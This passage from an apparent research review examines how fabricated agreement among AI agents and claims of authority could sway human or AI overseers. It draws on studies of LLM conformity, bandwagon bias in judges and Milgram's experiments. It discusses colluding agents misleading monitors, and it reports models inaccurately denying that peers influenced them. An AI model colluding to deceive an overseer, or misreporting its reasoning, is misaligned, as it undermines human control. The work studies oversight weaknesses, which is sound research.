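Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers provided real information, so they deserved some of their influence. Song and colleagues instead kept the information constant and varied only the number of agents. They had 94 people discuss online whether self-driving cars should be allowed on the roads and whether violent video games promote violence among young people. Each person talked with one, three or five agents, which supported the person's view on one topic and opposed it on the other. Everyone went through the same scripted arguments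 in the same order, made either by a single agent or by several taking turns. Since the extra agents added no arguments, they gave people no further reason to change their minds.

Three agents persuaded people more than one agent did. When agents disagreed with people, those who faced three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those who faced one moved 0.16 points away from it. Five agents did not produce a significantly larger shift than one. The number of agents mattered on only one of the two topics.

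Song and colleagues propose that some people resisted when five agents all disagreed with them, because the agents seemed to threaten their freedom to decide. The evidence for this backlash is weak. The hardening of opinion they measured with five agents occurred when the agents agreed with the person, so there was nothing to resist. When the agents disagreed, a backlash should have lowered the share of people who said the agents had changed their opinion at least somewhat, but that share rose from 18% with one agent to 29% with three and 37% with five.

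People who faced five opposing agents reported more pressure to agree on a questionnaire than people who faced one (3.75 versus 2.94 on a seven-point scale). Their reports of informational influence did not differ significantly. One participant compared the five agents to a high-school clique, "kinda like mean girls but with AI". The host agent that ran the discussion may have added to the pressure, as one participant recalled it stressing that the other agents agreed. The people who faced five agents were also about seven years younger on average than the rest, and the younger people in that group tended to report more pressure, so the number of agents may not account for all of the difference.

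### Opinions and facts

Song and colleagues conclude that groups of agents exert normative but not informational influence. Tsuchiya and Baba call their results a counterexample, because their participants treated agreement among advisers as a sign that the advice was correct.

The tasks account for much of this difference. Whether self-driving cars belong on the roads is partly a question of values, on which AI agents have no special authority, and people learn nothing more when a fifth agent repeats the same arguments. Predicting whether a defendant reoffended is a factual task, and another adviser with different reasons adds evidence. Code review is also a factual task, so Tsuchiya and Baba's result is more relevant to an overseer.

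The two studies also measured influence differently, and neither separated the two kinds cleanly. To measure informational influence, Song and colleagues asked, among other questions, whether the agents' opinion had influenced the person's decision, but someone who gave in to pressure could also answer yes. Tsuchiya and Baba rely partly on correlations. In two of the six groups with several advisers, people who rated the AI as more intelligent also switched to its answer more often, and in one group, people who felt more pressure switched more often. But they tested 18 such correlations, so about one would look significant by chance.

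In *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (Lee and Lee, 2026), 127 participants from Britain and the United States each joined a group chat with three AI agents. Each participant discussed both a factual statement, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family", and a matter of preference, such as whether customers must always leave a tip. For 41 people, all three agents opposed their initial view throughout four rounds of discussion. For another 43, one agent opposed them and two supported them throughout. The remaining 43 also began with one opponent and two supporters, but the two supporters changed sides in the third and fourth rounds. After each round, people rated their opinion from −50 to +50 and their confidence from 0 to 100.

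On matters of preference, only about one person in ten changed sides at any point, however many agents opposed them. On factual statements, 46% of people who faced unanimous opposition changed sides at least once, compared with 26% of those who faced a single opponent and 37% of those who watched the opposition grow. These differences were not statistically significant with about 40 people in each group. The difference between facts and preferences was much clearer. It fits informational influence better than normative influence, because people who only wanted to fit in could have done so most easily on preferences, where they had no right answer to give up.

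Lee and Lee's *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (April 2026), a shorter account of the same experiment, states that a unanimous panel speeds up changes of opinion and inflates confidence, but the full results support a weaker claim. On factual statements, unanimous opposition produced the largest changes of opinion, but this measure ignores direction, so it counts people who moved further from the agents' view the same as people who moved towards it. When Lee and Lee took direction into account, the three arrangements did not differ reliably in how far they moved opinions, and unanimous opposition did not raise confidence more than the other two. Moving towards the agents was also sometimes the right choice, because the agents opposed whatever view the person started with, even if it was wrong.

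Some participants suspected that the agreement was fabricated. One wrote that it "looked coordinated or scripted", and people who inferred coordinated pressure often held to their original view more firmly. Some people who had two supporters dismissed them as yes-men and took the lone opponent more seriously. The consent process had also warned everyone that they might be in a majority or a minority. Lee and Lee's figures, unlike Asch's, include suspicious people, so they may understate how strongly a unanimous panel affects someone who suspects nothing.

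### Watching an AI change its mind

Agents can also come to agree while a person watches, for example when one agent raises doubts about a code change and another answers them. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, staged this kind of agreement. An AI persuader spent five turns encouraging each of 480 Japanese crowdworkers to eat more healthily. A quarter of them talked to the persuader alone. The rest, in three groups, were joined by a second AI, Yuu, which acted as a fellow listener and was sceptical at first. Yuu accepted the persuader's case in the third turn for two of these groups and never accepted it for the other. The group that never saw Yuu persuaded had chatted with it beforehand, as had one of the two groups that did.

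Sasaki and Inaba used a five-point scale to compare the eating habits people reported beforehand with the habits they afterwards said they wanted. The figures below show how much more each group's answers shifted than those of the group in which Yuu kept disagreeing.

| Condition | Extra shift in attitude |
|---|---|
| Yuu gave in, after an earlier chat | 0.63 |
| Persuader alone | 0.36 |
| Yuu gave in, without an earlier chat | 0.20 |

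People who saw Yuu give in after a friendly chat shifted about 0.27 points more than those who had only the persuader, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those who saw Yuu give in without the chat shifted slightly less than the persuader-only group. The study therefore better supports the reverse of its title, that people shift less when an AI is not persuaded.

After the conversation, the participants also rated how far they had accepted the persuader's case at each turn. Acceptance rose sharply when Yuu gave in. Part of this rise was a recovery, because Yuu's earlier doubts had kept acceptance lower than it was among people who talked to the persuader alone. The jump resembles the reaction of Asch's subjects when an ally joined the majority. An overseer who watches agents argue and then agree should therefore check whether the objection received a good answer.

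### People who were not looking for collusion

None of the participants in these experiments was a trained overseer looking for collusion. Most were online workers, students or local residents, and more than two thirds of Lee and Lee's participants had never used a system with several AI agents. The experiments' results cannot show how a security engineer would respond to five agents that all approve a code change.

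An engineer who can check the code is like the adults who judged lines in front of robots, and could probably resist a wrong consensus about as well. An engineer who doesn't have time to check is more like Tsuchiya and Baba's participants. Training that engineer to expect collusion might reduce their trust in all agreement, honest or fabricated. The dissenting adviser had a similar effect in the income task, making people follow both correct and mistaken panels about half as often.

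## AI models facing a unanimous wrong majority

The overseer of a team of agents may itself be an AI model. It reads the agents' verdicts in the same text as the work it is judging, and those verdicts can change its answer. This can happen even though the model never meets the agents and has no standing among them to lose, which might make normative influence seem irrelevant.

### Asch's test for a language model

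To adapt Asch's experiment, researchers first have a model answer a question alone. They then show it the answers of several other participants and ask again. These participants are invented, and the researchers write their answers into the prompt, the text that the model receives. Researchers calculate the conformity rate using only the questions that the model got right at first.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) argue in *LLMs Trust Their Own* that researchers lose little by inventing the peers, because a model receives everything as text and cannot distinguish an invented answer from one that another agent wrote. However, the method leaves out back-and-forth among live agents.

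Asch's subjects could see which line was right, but language models can't, so most researchers test them on quiz questions with known answers. Soffer and colleagues also used a version of the line task, with rows of equals signs as the lines. The smallest models they tested, with up to 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), got only 48% of the line questions right when they answered alone.

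### Misleading a model and correcting it

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, gave four small open-weight models 2,500 multiple-choice questions, including logic puzzles and questions about school science and common misconceptions. Each model answered, saw one-line answers from six named peers, and answered again with its first answer still in view. In some trials all six peers gave the same wrong answer, and in others all six were correct. In the baseline trials, three peers were correct and the other three each gave a different wrong answer.

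With mixed peers, the models changed 15.6% of their correct answers to wrong ones. This rose to 62.9% with six wrong peers. The models corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers with mixed peers and 51.5% with six correct peers. The effect of six wrong peers varied widely by model, with Gemma-2-9B abandoning 18% of its correct answers for wrong ones and Qwen2.5-7B abandoning 96%.

Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. They caution, however, that a model can be corrected only on questions it first got wrong, which are probably harder. The peers also gave answers without reasons, which may be enough to make a model doubt a correct answer but not enough to help it solve a problem.

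The baseline also makes the contrast look larger than it is. Three of the six peers in the mixed group already backed the correct answer, so a unanimous correct group added only three supporters, while a unanimous wrong group removed those three and put all six peers behind one wrong answer. Without the baseline, the comparison is between 62.9% and 51.5%, and Qwen2.5-7B followed correct groups slightly more often than wrong ones.

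Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, found the opposite imbalance in 23 open-weight models, all larger than the four that Qu and colleagues tested. Hussain and Nielbo used MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects; GPQA, a set of hard science questions; and SimpleQA, which asks for isolated facts.

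| What the peers did | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer: correct answers switched to the peer's | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Four wrong peers: correct answers switched to the peers' | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Unanimous correct peers: wrong answers corrected | 59.6% | 70.0% | 94.3% |

On all three tests, correct groups changed models' wrong answers more often than wrong groups changed their correct ones. Difficulty can evidently make a model either harder or easier to correct. The model may be unable to see why a hard answer is right, but it also has less reason to keep its own. It therefore remains unclear whether models in general are easier to mislead than to correct. In both experiments, a unanimous wrong group led models to abandon many correct answers.

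In Qu and colleagues' experiment, models facing six wrong peers also changed 56.8% of their initially wrong answers to the group's wrong answer. If honest agents read fabricated agreement before they report, some will probably go along with it, and an overseer who reads all the reports will see even more agreement.

### Authority labels

Qu and colleagues repeated these trials after giving one of the six peers an authority cue, such as "team leader". In mixed groups, the cue raised harmful revision from 15.6% to 20.6% and lowered beneficial revision from 32.7% to 30.4%. When all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, the cue added only about two percentage points. The labelled peer gave an answer but no orders, so these figures do not measure obedience to a superior.

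In a further test, all the labelled peers backed one answer and all the unlabelled peers backed another. As the number of labelled peers rose from one to five, models became more likely to switch to the labelled peers' answer, by about 30 points when it was correct and 28 when it was wrong. Qu and colleagues take this as evidence that models follow authority labels regardless of correctness. But each additional labelled peer also moved one vote to that side, turning a minority of one into a majority of five, so the rise could be due largely to the votes. The single label in a mixed group is a cleaner test, and its effect was small.

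### Peers from the same group

Soffer and colleagues tested whether it matters who the peers are, using 12 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and nine tasks. Seven peers each answered with only a letter. Unlike Qu and colleagues, they asked the second question in a new conversation, so the model never saw its own first answer. When the peers had no labels, models switched to the group's wrong answer in 13.3% of trials. The small model Llama-3.2-3B switched in 40.8% of trials, and the other eleven averaged about 11%.

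The researchers then told each model which group it belonged to and labelled every peer as "Blue" or "Green", as an AI assistant or a human, or by model family. Averaged over the three divisions, conformity rose to 16.7% when the wrong majority came from the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when it came from the other group. The drop for the other group was largest with the meaningless colour labels, where conformity fell to 4.2%. However, models followed human majorities 11.8% of the time, which was not reliably different from the rate for unlabelled peers.

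These models conformed most, at 17.4%, when the wrong majority consisted of fellow AI assistants. An AI overseer that reads reports from other AI agents is in this position. But the rate was only four percentage points higher than with unlabelled peers, a far smaller difference than that between one model and another.

Labels describing the peers as safe had a larger effect. Conformity was 19.6% when the prompt described the wrong majority as "safety-aligned" or "safety-audited", and 6.2% when it described the majority as unaligned or unaudited. The model had no way to check these labels. An overseer should therefore be shown such a description only if something outside the conversation has confirmed it.

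### One correct voice among wrong ones

Asch's subjects erred only a quarter as often when they had an ally who gave the correct answer. When Soffer and colleagues tested AI models with one of the seven unlabelled peers answering correctly, average conformity barely changed, from 13.3% to 14.1%. All four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed slightly less with an ally, while five of the eight smaller ones conformed more. The smaller models mostly abandoned the wrong answer only as the correct peers approached a majority.

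Group labels produced a stranger result. The table gives the conformity rate for each combination of wrong majority and correct ally.

| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's own group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

An ally who gave the correct answer made no reliable difference when it came from the same group as the majority. An ally from the opposite group strengthened whatever effect the majority's label already had. When the majority belonged to the model's own group, hearing the correct answer from an outsider made the model more likely to give the wrong one. When the groups were AI assistants and humans, for example, a correct human ally raised conformity from 17.4% to 20.0%. The opposite-group ally may have this effect because the labels stand out more when both groups are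 present, so the model gives more weight to which group each answer comes from. A lone correct objection may do little good if the overseer model treats its source as an outsider, as it might treat a human who objects after several AI reviewers have approved a code change.

Hussain and Nielbo had better results with a dissenter. When one peer gave the correct answer, conformity fell from 22.8% to 15.3% on MMLU and from 71.0% to 54.9% on SimpleQA. They used four peers, so a single dissenter made up a larger share of the group than in Soffer and colleagues' experiment. Their models were also mostly larger than those that conformed more with an ally. A dissenter who gave a different wrong answer hardly helped, so the content of the dissent mattered more to these models than the broken unanimity. In Asch's experiments, a wrong dissenter did make subjects more independent.

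### More wrong peers

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced BenchForm, a benchmark of 3,299 reasoning and language questions. In one version, six peers answer several earlier questions correctly, then all give a wrong answer to the test question. An overseer would face a similar situation if agents built up a good record before colluding. Of the questions OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered correctly alone, it got 17.3% wrong when three of the six peers were wrong and 37.9% wrong when all six were.

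The increase was not smooth in every model. Llama3.1-405B lost 15.3% of its correct answers with six wrong peers but 29.7% with five, so a single correct dissenter seemed to increase the loss. In these trials, the dissenter had answered the earlier questions wrongly while the other peers had answered them correctly, so the model may have reasonably learned to distrust it.

A good record made wrong peers more persuasive to GPT-4o but less persuasive to Gemma2-27B. With six wrong peers, GPT-4o lost 37.9% of its correct answers when the earlier questions were included and 24.4% when they were not. Gemma2-27B lost 28.4% with the earlier questions and 39.7% without them.

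The first wrong peer seems to matter most. In Hussain and Nielbo's results, one wrong peer had between half and two thirds of the effect of four. This pattern does not by itself show that models discount later peers, because a model that has already switched its answer cannot switch again. Very few colluding agents would still have much of the effect of a larger group.

### Step-by-step reasoning

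In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, asking a model to explain its reasoning before answering halved conformity, from 13.3% to 6.7%, and most of the effects of group labels disappeared. Models then conformed 8.1% of the time when the majority came from their own group and 5.6% when it came from the other group, and neither rate differed reliably from 6.7%.

These trials contained only wrong majorities, so a model that had begun to ignore all peers would also have scored well. Qu and colleagues tested models against both wrong and correct majorities. Step-by-step reasoning cut harmful revision from 63.9% to 36.5% when all peers were wrong, but it also cut beneficial revision from 52.7% to 32.5% when all peers were correct. Asking the models to reflect on the conversation and reconsider had a similar effect, because they tended to return to their first answers, whether or not those were correct.

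Hussain and Nielbo found this trade-off in nearly every method they tried. Five of their six methods asked for an immediate answer, with instructions such as to think independently or to change an answer only for a reason the model could name. The instructions that made models more resistant to wrong peers also made them less willing to accept correct ones. On MMLU, the strongest of the five helped models keep 7.9 points more of their correct answers but reduced beneficial revision by 15.3 points.

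The sixth method, step-by-step reasoning, avoided the trade-off between resistance and openness to correction in MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics. There it preserved 7.2 points more of the correct answers and raised beneficial revision by 9.6 points. It had no clear effect in subjects that depend on recall. On GPQA, where the models could rarely complete the derivation, they again became more resistant and less open to correction. Hussain and Nielbo explain that right and wrong peers look the same from inside the conversation, so a new instruction cannot help a model tell them apart, but a successful derivation gives it evidence that did not come from the peers.

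Qu and colleagues' logic puzzles can also be solved by reasoning, yet reasoning still made their models less open to correction. The models were smaller and may have made more mistakes in their derivations. Their first reasoning was also still in their context when they answered again, which could have anchored them to it.

### Frontier models and the choice of a word

The models in these experiments are mostly small or old. In October 2026, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six recent ones, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. They asked a few questions many times each, rather than many questions once. A model's answers vary between attempts, so a hundred attempts show how strongly it leans towards each answer, and comparing two sets of attempts shows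 how far a group shifts that leaning.

The experiment used ten sentences, each missing a word. A model filled each blank 100 times to show which words it preferred. Another model then supplied words that the first had never written, some close in meaning to its favourite and others far. Next, the first model chose among four words 100 times alone and 100 times after seeing the answers of one, two, five or ten other participants. These participants all chose the word in a selected pair that the first model had chosen less often when alone.

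For a sentence about hikers and the view from a summit, GPT-6 Sol always chose "breathtaking" over "spectacular" when it answered alone. It chose "spectacular" in 9% of attempts when one participant did, and in 99% when two did. But it never chose "obstructed", even when ten participants did.

The same pattern held on average. The table shows how many percentage points the group's word gained when ten participants chose it over the model's favourite.

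| The group's word | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Another word that the model often wrote itself | 49 |
| A new word, close in meaning to the favourite | 30 |
| A new word, somewhat similar in meaning | 24 |
| A new word, far in meaning | 0 |

For words that the model often wrote itself, the gain was already 22 points with one participant. For every kind of word, the gain changed little between five and ten participants. With ten participants, it was smallest for Claude Opus 5.5, at 33 points, and largest for Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 73.

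These shifts are not error rates, because "spectacular" is a good word for a view and a group's preference is reasonable evidence about which of two suitable words a test-setter had in mind. The experiment shows that recent models still respond strongly to invented agreement when the alternatives are close, and that they ignored it when the group's word meant something quite different. It used only ten sentences of one type, so it cannot establish how these models would treat a wrong verdict on a piece of work. If the pattern carries over, fabricated agreement would strongly affect an AI overseer's judgment of borderline cases but have little effect on whether it accepts an obvious fault.

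### Why the rates differ so much

The four experiments that count abandoned correct answers give very different figures for a unanimous wrong group:

| Experiment | Models | Wrong peers | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | 4, with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 6 | 63% on average, 18% to 96% by model |
| Weng and colleagues, no earlier questions | 12, with 7 to 405 billion where known | 6 | 9% to 95% by model |
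| Hussain and Nielbo | 23, with 14 to 70 billion | 4 | 23%, 55% and 71% on three tests |
| Soffer and colleagues | 12, with 3 to 72 billion | 7 | 13% on average |

The first two experiments count any wrong answer, while the last two count only the group's answer. This difference explains little of the gap, because models that abandon their answer usually switch to the group's. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, they did so 84% of the time on MMLU.

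Difficulty explains much more. Across the 57 subjects in MMLU, Hussain and Nielbo found that the fewer questions models got right alone in a subject, the more often a wrong group changed their correct answers (a correlation of −0.92). Part of this comes from lucky guesses, which a model has little basis to keep. To reduce the influence of guessing, Hussain and Nielbo looked only at answers that a model had kept when one peer contradicted it. Four wrong peers still changed 15% of these on MMLU and 34% on GPQA.

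Model size matters mainly because larger models can solve more tasks on their own. Soffer and colleagues found that larger models solved many more of the tasks alone, but size did not reliably predict conformity unless the models reasoned first or had an ally. Hussain and Nielbo found no relationship between conformity and the number of parameters a model uses at a time. Weng and colleagues, however, found that larger models were more independent. Within the Qwen2 family, the 7B model lost 95% of its correct answers when faced with six wrong peers, while the 72B model lost 29%.

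The starkest disagreement is over a single model, Qwen2.5-7B. It abandoned 96% of its correct answers in Qu and colleagues' experiment, while Soffer and colleagues report conformity of at most 17% for it and every other model except Llama-3.2-3B. Size and knowledge can't explain the difference because the model is the same, and the two experiments share some sources of questions, so the most likely cause is the prompt. Qu and colleagues showed the model its earlier answer, told it that other people had now shared theirs, and said it could keep its answer or change it. A model might take that as a hint that it had made a mistake. Soffer and colleagues asked the question afresh and told the model to be precise and confident.

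A test by Qu and colleagues supports this explanation. When all six peers said they were unsure, the four models still changed 25% of their answers, and two of them changed about 44%. Some apparent conformity may be a reaction to being asked twice. Nobody has varied these features of the prompt one at a time, so their separate effects remain unknown.

The peers' wording has a smaller effect. Hussain and Nielbo found that conformity on MMLU was 19% when peers claimed to be certain, 23% when they simply stated an answer, and 25% when they gave a one-line reason with it.

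No single number can therefore describe how much AI models conform. Anyone who uses a model as an overseer would have to measure that model's conformity with the prompt and kind of work it will face.

### Models as judges

Developers often use a language model to judge which of two answers is better. This is closer to reviewing than taking a quiz is, because the judge can see the work. Bandwagon bias is a judge's tendency to favour the answer that most people supposedly prefer, whether or not it is better. Researchers measure it by adding a sentence to the prompt claiming, for example, that 90% of people prefer one answer.

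*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that judges resisted this claim, and every other irrelevant cue in the test, better when they reasoned before giving a verdict. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a bandwagon cue lowered judges' scores more on average than any of the six other cues, which included authority, prestige and length.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested 15 AI judges by telling them that 60% to 90% of people preferred the worse answer. Seven were language models from 2024 and 2026. The other eight were typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text and cost far less to run. Several of the decision models sided with the supposed favourite. Across a range of biases, the decision models were more easily swayed than the 2026 language models. Most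 cues mainly overturned verdicts that the decision model had been unsure of, which matches the pattern in quiz questions. This weakness matters because people are likely to use such cheap models as overseers.

Judges also respond to labels on the work itself. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports that they preferred answers labelled as an expert's, then a human's, then a language model's, and lastly those of unknown origin. This may be compatible with Soffer and colleagues' finding that models follow AI majorities more than human ones, because a label on an answer's author is different from a label on the voters who chose it. Soffer and colleagues had also told each model that it was an AI among AIs and humans.

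### From quiz questions to reviewing work

An AI overseer that reads five reports that a code change is safe differs from these models in ways that could make it either harder or easier to mislead. It can examine the change and may be able to run the code. Hussain and Nielbo expect the result of such a check to protect a model better than reasoning does, because the check does not rely on the model's own derivation, but they have not tested this. But agents' reports usually contain reasons as well as a verdict, and wrong peers were slightly more persuasive when they gave reasons. A subtle flaw in a long change also resembles the hard questions, on which models gave way most, more than the easy ones.

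The quiz results also cannot show whether models trust agreement too much. When models answered SimpleQA questions alone, they were right only 9% of the time. A model that is wrong so often should usually follow four peers who agree, unless it has reason to suspect them. The 71% conformity rate on that test may therefore reflect a sensible policy that fails when someone fabricates the agreement. Judging the policy would require knowing how often peers are right in practice, but in these experiments the researchers chose how often they were right. An overseer that cannot check the work faces the same problem. Instructions to be more independent would make it reject good work along with bad.

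The person responsible for an AI overseer can't rely on asking it why it accepted something. Weng and colleagues questioned models about answers on which they had followed the group. GPT-4o denied that the others had influenced it in 241 of 258 cases, while Llama3-70B admitted it in 160 of 254. Some models admit influence more often than others, but a denial is weak evidence of independence. Comparing the overseer's verdicts on the same work with and without the agents' reports would test their influence more directly.

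## Authority in Milgram's experiments and in tests of AI auditors

Colluding agents could make their agreement more persuasive by appealing to authority. Besides reporting that a code change is safe, they might claim to be security experts or say that the head of security has already approved it. The best-known evidence on obedience to authority comes from experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran in 1961 and 1962. Recent experiments have tested how AI models, including models acting on an auditor's behalf, respond to orders and claims of authority.

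### Milgram's baseline experiment

Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, recruited 40 men from around New Haven for what he called a study of memory at Yale University. Each man was paired with another apparent volunteer, who was really an accountant trained for the part. A rigged draw made the subject the "teacher" and the accountant the "learner". The experimenter, in a grey technician's coat, strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist. The subject sat at a machine with 30 switches labelled from 15 to 450 volts and received a real 45-volt sample shock.

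The subject tested the learner's memory for word pairs and had to punish each wrong answer with a shock one switch higher than the last. The learner gave about three wrong answers for every right one, and the shocks were fake. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering, and after pounding again at 315 volts he made no more sound. The experimenter told the subject to treat silence as a wrong answer. If the subject balked, the experimenter gave up to four replies in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the subject still refused after the fourth, the session ended. The experimenter had no power to punish anyone, and the subjects knew they would keep their $4.50 fee whatever they did.

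Of the 40 men, none stopped before 300 volts, 14 stopped between 300 and 375 volts, and 26 (65%) continued to 450. Yale psychology students who read a description of the experiment had predicted that about 1% would go that far. Many subjects sweated, trembled or stuttered, and Milgram concluded that they were often acting against their own values.

Milgram listed features of the situation that might explain the result, including Yale's reputation, the little time subjects had to think, and their uncertainty about what a psychologist may ask of people. The experimenter also assured subjects that the shocks caused no permanent damage. A subject who believed this was relying on an apparent expert for a fact he could not check, which is informational influence. Obedience in this experiment was therefore not only a response to pressure.

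### How obedience varied between conditions

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment, with 20 or 40 subjects in each. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined the 21 versions in which obeying meant going to 450 volts. Of the 740 subjects, 323 did so, or 43.6%. The rates in individual versions varied enormously:

| Condition | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else pressed the switches while the subject read the questions | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
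| Two fellow teachers urged the subject to obey | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
| Standard version, with the learner's cries audible from the next room | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Experimenter left after putting a fellow teacher in charge of shock levels | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Experimenter left after telling the subject to continue alone | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Experimenter left, and a fellow teacher suggested shock levels without being in charge | 4 of 20 (20%) |
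| Two experimenters disagreed about whether to continue | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Two fellow teachers kept proposing higher shocks, with no order from the experimenter | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |
| Two fellow teachers refused to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| The subject chose the shock level freely | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

Haslam and colleagues identified eight features that independently predicted obedience. The strongest predictor was whether the experimenter gave explicit orders to increase the shocks, followed by whether fellow teachers defied the experimenter. Obedience was lower when the experimenter was absent, when two experimenters disagreed, and when the subject was physically close to the learner or already knew him. It was higher when the subject did not deliver the shocks himself.

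The fellow teachers in these experiments resemble a group of agreeing agents because they have no authority of their own. When they backed the experimenter's orders, obedience was only 10 points higher than in the standard version, a difference too small to be reliable. When they pushed for stronger shocks without his orders, few subjects went to the maximum. In that version, the lowest of the three teachers' proposals set the shock, so one person could keep the level down. Peers who agreed with each other therefore had little effect here without an authority behind them, while peers who refused had a large effect even though the experimenter kept insisting.

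A fellow teacher could also gain authority from the experimenter. When the experimenter had put him in charge, 55% of subjects went to the maximum shock, compared with 20% when he only made suggestions. Haslam and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the lack of a clear direction. With only 20 subjects in each version, chance could account for part of the gap.

The synthesis by Haslam and colleagues offers little support for the idea that prestige produced the obedience. Moving the experiment from Yale to a dingy office in Bridgeport had no reliable effect once they accounted for the other features. Their analysis linked less legitimate authorities with more obedience, though they suspect this result is a statistical artefact. Several of the eight features varied in only one version of the experiment, so the analysis cannot separate their effects from those of anything else unusual about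 that version. For example, the experimenters disagreed with each other in only one version, which had 20 sessions.

### Replications and doubts about the shocks

Ethical rules now prevent a full repetition of Milgram's experiment. Jerry Burger of Santa Clara University ran a partial one in 2006 with screened participants and stopped at 150 volts. In his version, 70% were willing to continue past that point, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's comparable condition. Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Milgram Experiment in Authoritarian Times* quotes a description of Burger's obedience rate as "only slightly lower". His result supports Milgram's figures for the early part of a session, but it does not show how many people would have gone to 450 volts.

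It also casts some doubt on how much a defiant peer reduces obedience. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, a teaching resource, reports that seeing a peer refuse made no difference in Burger's experiment. Milgram's subjects had seen two peers refuse, and they had many more chances to follow the example before their sessions ended. Either difference might explain why the results conflict.

*Perpetrator as a Potential Victim* (2017) reports an experiment based on Milgram's, with 20 people in each of two conditions. Nearly all of them obeyed instructions to press the successive switches, even when they expected to change places with the learner and receive shocks for their own mistakes.

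A different objection is that many of Milgram's subjects did not believe they were hurting anyone. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019) describes a re-analysis in which Gina Perry and three colleagues concluded that some subjects found the set-up convincing, others did not, and each group acted on what it believed. An earlier analysis of 91 conversations recorded just after the sessions found that most obedient subjects justified continuing by saying that the learner was not really being harmed.

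Those explanations don't necessarily show disbelief, because people who have just appeared to torture a stranger have a reason to play down the harm, and the experimenter had told them that the shocks did no lasting damage. In Milgram's first experiment, subjects rated the pain of the last shocks at an average of 13.4 on a 14-point scale. Their visible distress is also hard to explain if most of them thought the shocks were fake. Disbelief probably accounts for only some of the obedience.

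Some of Perry's subjects may have continued because they assumed that a respectable university would not let anyone come to harm. This is still a problem for oversight, because a reviewer who approves a doubtful code change on the assumption that someone must have tested it reasons in much the same way.

### What the obedient subjects did between shocks

Critics such as Lönnqvist object to how Milgram staged and reported his work. Kaposi and Sumeghy (2026), in *From legitimate to illegitimate violence*, instead used the sound recordings to check whether the obedient subjects had followed instructions. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, reports that the two researchers coded 136 sessions from four conditions close to the standard version. For each shock, the subject had to read a question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press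 the switch and read out the correct answer.

No subject who went to 450 volts followed the procedure throughout. On average, these subjects broke it in 48.4% of their shock sequences. Subjects who eventually refused broke it in 30.6% of theirs before they stopped. Robbins reports in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned* that when the learner was protesting, obedient subjects read the next question over him 28.7% of the time, compared with 9.4% for the others. A learner who could not hear the question was bound to fail it and receive another shock.

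The obedient subjects stayed longer, which explains part of this contrast. They had more sequences in which to make a mistake, and violations became more common as the protests grew louder. But Robbins reports that obedient subjects also talked over the learner more often in every sequence that contained a protest, so session length cannot be the full explanation.

Kaposi and Sumeghy argue that the experiment had lost its scientific justification by this stage, and that the experimenter's silence about the broken rules helped to coerce the subjects. The recordings don't establish why people skipped steps, and stress or forgetfulness would produce many of the same violations. But subjects kept performing the one step the experimenter insisted on while neglecting others that he let them skip. A reviewer under pressure might likewise keep issuing approvals after abandoning some of the checks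 that make them meaningful.

These criticisms weaken Milgram's explanation of obedience more than his counts of how many subjects obeyed. The introduction to *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, which reports a later experiment, similarly calls his findings compelling but his explanation increasingly unconvincing. Milgram had argued that people under authority enter an "agentic state", seeing themselves as instruments of someone else's will. A rival explanation is that subjects continued because they identified with the experimenter's scientific purpose, but this fits poorly with the fact that some stopped running the memory test properly.

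Robbins also cites an observation by the psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam that nobody continued after the fourth reply, the only one phrased as a direct order. This is evidence against the idea that people obey any command, but it does not show that orders backfire, because anyone who heard the fourth reply had already resisted three times. Many people will still do something they think is wrong when a person in authority insists, though the proportion varies too much with the circumstances for a single figure to describe it.

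### From the experimenter to the overseer

Unlike Milgram's subjects, an overseer outranks the agents and can reject their work, so the agents have to borrow authority by claiming expertise or relaying someone else's approval. The nearest parallel in Milgram's work is the fellow teacher whom the experimenter put in charge. The experimenter really had handed over control, but an overseer told that a manager has approved a code change may have only the agents' word for it.

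Milgram's subjects had to decide whether to do something, while an overseer has to decide whether something is true. The overseer's main risk is believing a false claim of approval, which Milgram did not study.

An AI overseer is more like Milgram's subjects in that it takes instructions from people who do outrank it. *PAVE* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment in which language models played Milgram's subjects and reproduced the human pattern. This is weak evidence about how the models would behave in a job, since many textbooks describe Milgram's results and the models may have been repeating them.

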